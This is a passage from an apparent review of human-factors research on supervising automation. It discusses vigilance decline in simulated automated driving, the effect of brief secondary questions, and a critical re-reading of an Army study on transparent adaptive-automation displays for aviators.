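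Accuracy did not change over the sessions, but theta activity after the simulator's errors was weaker at the end than at the beginning. Researchers associate theta waves, which are brain waves of 4 to 8 cycles a second, with monitoring for errors. The weaker activity could be an early sign of declining supervision that would eventually lead to missed errors. Somon and colleagues point out that participants could also have got used to a simulator that was so often wrong and needed less effort to judge it. Because participants missed few errors throughout, the experiment can't show whether the change was harmful.

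The high error rate is less of a problem when the question is how the brain responds to errors. Somon and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study in which a character made errors 70% of the time and observers' brains still responded differently to errors and correct actions. The response evidently doesn't require errors to be rare. But how often people check a machine probably depends on how often they expect it to fail, so the study would not justify using a high error rate to estimate how many failures operators miss.

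### Watching the road with nothing else to do

Partly automated cars steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when the system can't deal with a hazard. These drivers have less to do than when they drive by hand, so they should supervise well if extra work is the only thing that impairs supervision.

Mishler and Chen report in *Boring but Demanding* that Greenlee and colleagues studied people monitoring a simulated automated drive in 2018. As time went on, participants detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly, and they rated the work as demanding and stressful. In a 2019 follow-up, participants did worse when hazards could appear in more places or when traffic passed more often. Monitoring can therefore be tiring in itself, even though the person doing it is sitting still.

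Mishler and Chen tested whether a secondary task could reduce the decline. Their 117 participants, licensed drivers with an average age of 20.5, watched a 45-minute video of a simulated drive. A car passed in the opposite lane every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 cars crossed the centre line. Participants had five seconds to press the space bar each time a car crossed.

A third of the participants had no other task. The others heard eight recorded questions during the drive and answered yes or no aloud. One group heard general knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The other heard questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour, so they had to look for the answer.

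| Added task | Hazards detected | Average workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 8.40 |
| General-knowledge questions | 98.0% | 7.41 |
| Questions about the road | 94.5% | 8.35 |

Across all three groups, detection fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the hazards to 93.8% in the last, and average response time rose from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds. Detection declined less among participants who answered general-knowledge questions, and their advantage was reliable in the second half of the drive. The questions did not prevent responses from slowing, and the differences in workload ratings could easily have arisen by chance.

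Adding work therefore improved supervision in this experiment, but only slightly. Participants who were asked no questions missed about four of the 68 hazards each, and those asked general-knowledge questions missed one or two. The decline without questions was also far smaller than the loss in the gauge experiments, where people with constant automation and manual tasks missed two failures in three. Like the simple visual task of 1996, the drive shows that people can get worse at monitoring without any competing work, but not that boredom does as much harm as tracking.

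The reason the questions about the road failed to help is less certain. Mishler and Chen suggest that both kinds of question made participants more alert, but that looking for a road sign used the same visual resources as watching for hazards and cancelled the benefit. This agrees with Wickens's account of separate resources, but participants' inability to look in two places at once would also explain the result. Neither explanation is easy to test here, because the researchers never asked a question while a hazard was on the screen.

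That precaution also limits how far the results apply to secondary tasks in general. The eight questions acted as short breaks. They came on average less than once every five minutes, took little thought and were over before the next hazard. A driver in a real car might face a hazard while answering. Placing some hazards during the questions would show whether the benefit between questions outweighs the harm during them.

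Earlier studies reviewed by Mishler and Chen suggest that the effect of an added task depends on its timing. A brief spoken task every 15 minutes improved truck driving in a long simulated drive, and air traffic monitoring no longer declined when participants clicked on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. But in laboratory monitoring tasks, performance declined faster when participants also had to hold words or positions in memory. The helpful tasks were mostly short and left participants free to monitor in between, while the harmful ones overlapped continuously with the monitoring, as continuous tracking does.

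The drive was also an unusual kind of supervision, because participants looked for dangerous cars rather than mistakes by their own car's automation, and the hazards were frequent. About 1.7 appeared per minute in the part of the drive that contained them, more than eight times the rate of automation failures in the more reliable version of the 1993 gauge task. All the participants knew how to drive, but pressing a space bar during a video was new to them, so only one of the three kinds of unfamiliarity was absent. If hazards had been as rare as they are on a motorway, boredom might have harmed performance more, but the researchers would have had almost no misses to count.

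### When the display itself adds work

Supervisors can also become busier because the automation gives them more information to read. Designers call a display *transparent* if it shows what the automation is doing and why. A transparent display could reduce a supervisor's work by making mistakes easier to see, or increase it by adding another panel to check.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 Army aviators at a US Army laboratory. The aviators averaged about 2,590 flight hours. They did four ten-minute sessions on a version of the MATB in which a computer estimated their workload from the tasks on the screen. When the estimate rose too high, the computer either suggested automating a task or automated it without the aviator's approval. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimate and the limits at which the computer would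 act.

Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display increased workload, and they recommend hiding such information during demanding phases of flight. They base this claim on a combined analysis of ten measures, including questionnaires, pupil size, heart activity and task scores, which found a reliable difference between the displays (p = .002). But a combined test shows only that the pattern of scores differed, so the individual measures are needed to establish the direction of the difference.

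Those measures do not support the claim well. The average NASA-TLX rating was 61.0 with the transparent display and 61.4 without it, a difference well within chance, and the ratings that aviators gave during the task did not differ reliably either. Only two of the ten measures differed reliably between displays, the scores for handling several tasks efficiently and for responding to warning lights. Both appear to be better with the transparent display in the published averages, which were about 0.80 compared with 0.63 for efficiency and 67.5 compared with 65.2 for warning lights.

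Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of these scores before the analysis so that higher numbers would mean more workload, which may have caused confusion about the direction of the effect. Unless the published averages are wrong, the experiment gives no good reason to think that the extra panel made the aviators' work harder. Their conclusion that hiding the panel helped aviators predict what would happen next has the same problem, since average scores on those questions were about 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it.

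Earlier research also offers little evidence that transparency generally requires extra effort from the supervisor. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency had promising effects on performance without adding workload when people responded to a computer's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display. A separate panel like the Army's could still add workload in some settings, particularly if a supervisor has to interrupt another visual task to read it.

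The Army experiment also differs from a standard test of supervision with tracking because the aviators' manual work kept changing. Tracking was one of the tasks that the computer could take over, so the load depended partly on the computer's decisions and, in some sessions, on whether the aviator accepted its suggestions. On average, aviators left tasks to the automation only about 6% to 15% of the time, so they spent most of each session doing several jobs by hand, and supervision was a small part of their work.

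Vogl and colleagues treated spending less time looking at an automated task as a sign of trust. Aviators spent about 13% of their looking time on the automated fuel task when they had chosen whether to automate it, compared with about 26% when the computer had decided for them. The researchers interpret the lower share as healthier reliance on the automation. In the gauge experiments, however, looking less at an automated task is one way people come to miss its failures. The Army's automation performed at only about 80% on the fuel task, so aviators had good reason to keep checking it. The experiment didn't measure how many of the automation's mistakes the aviators caught, so it can't show whether those who looked less were trusting it sensibly or supervising it badly.
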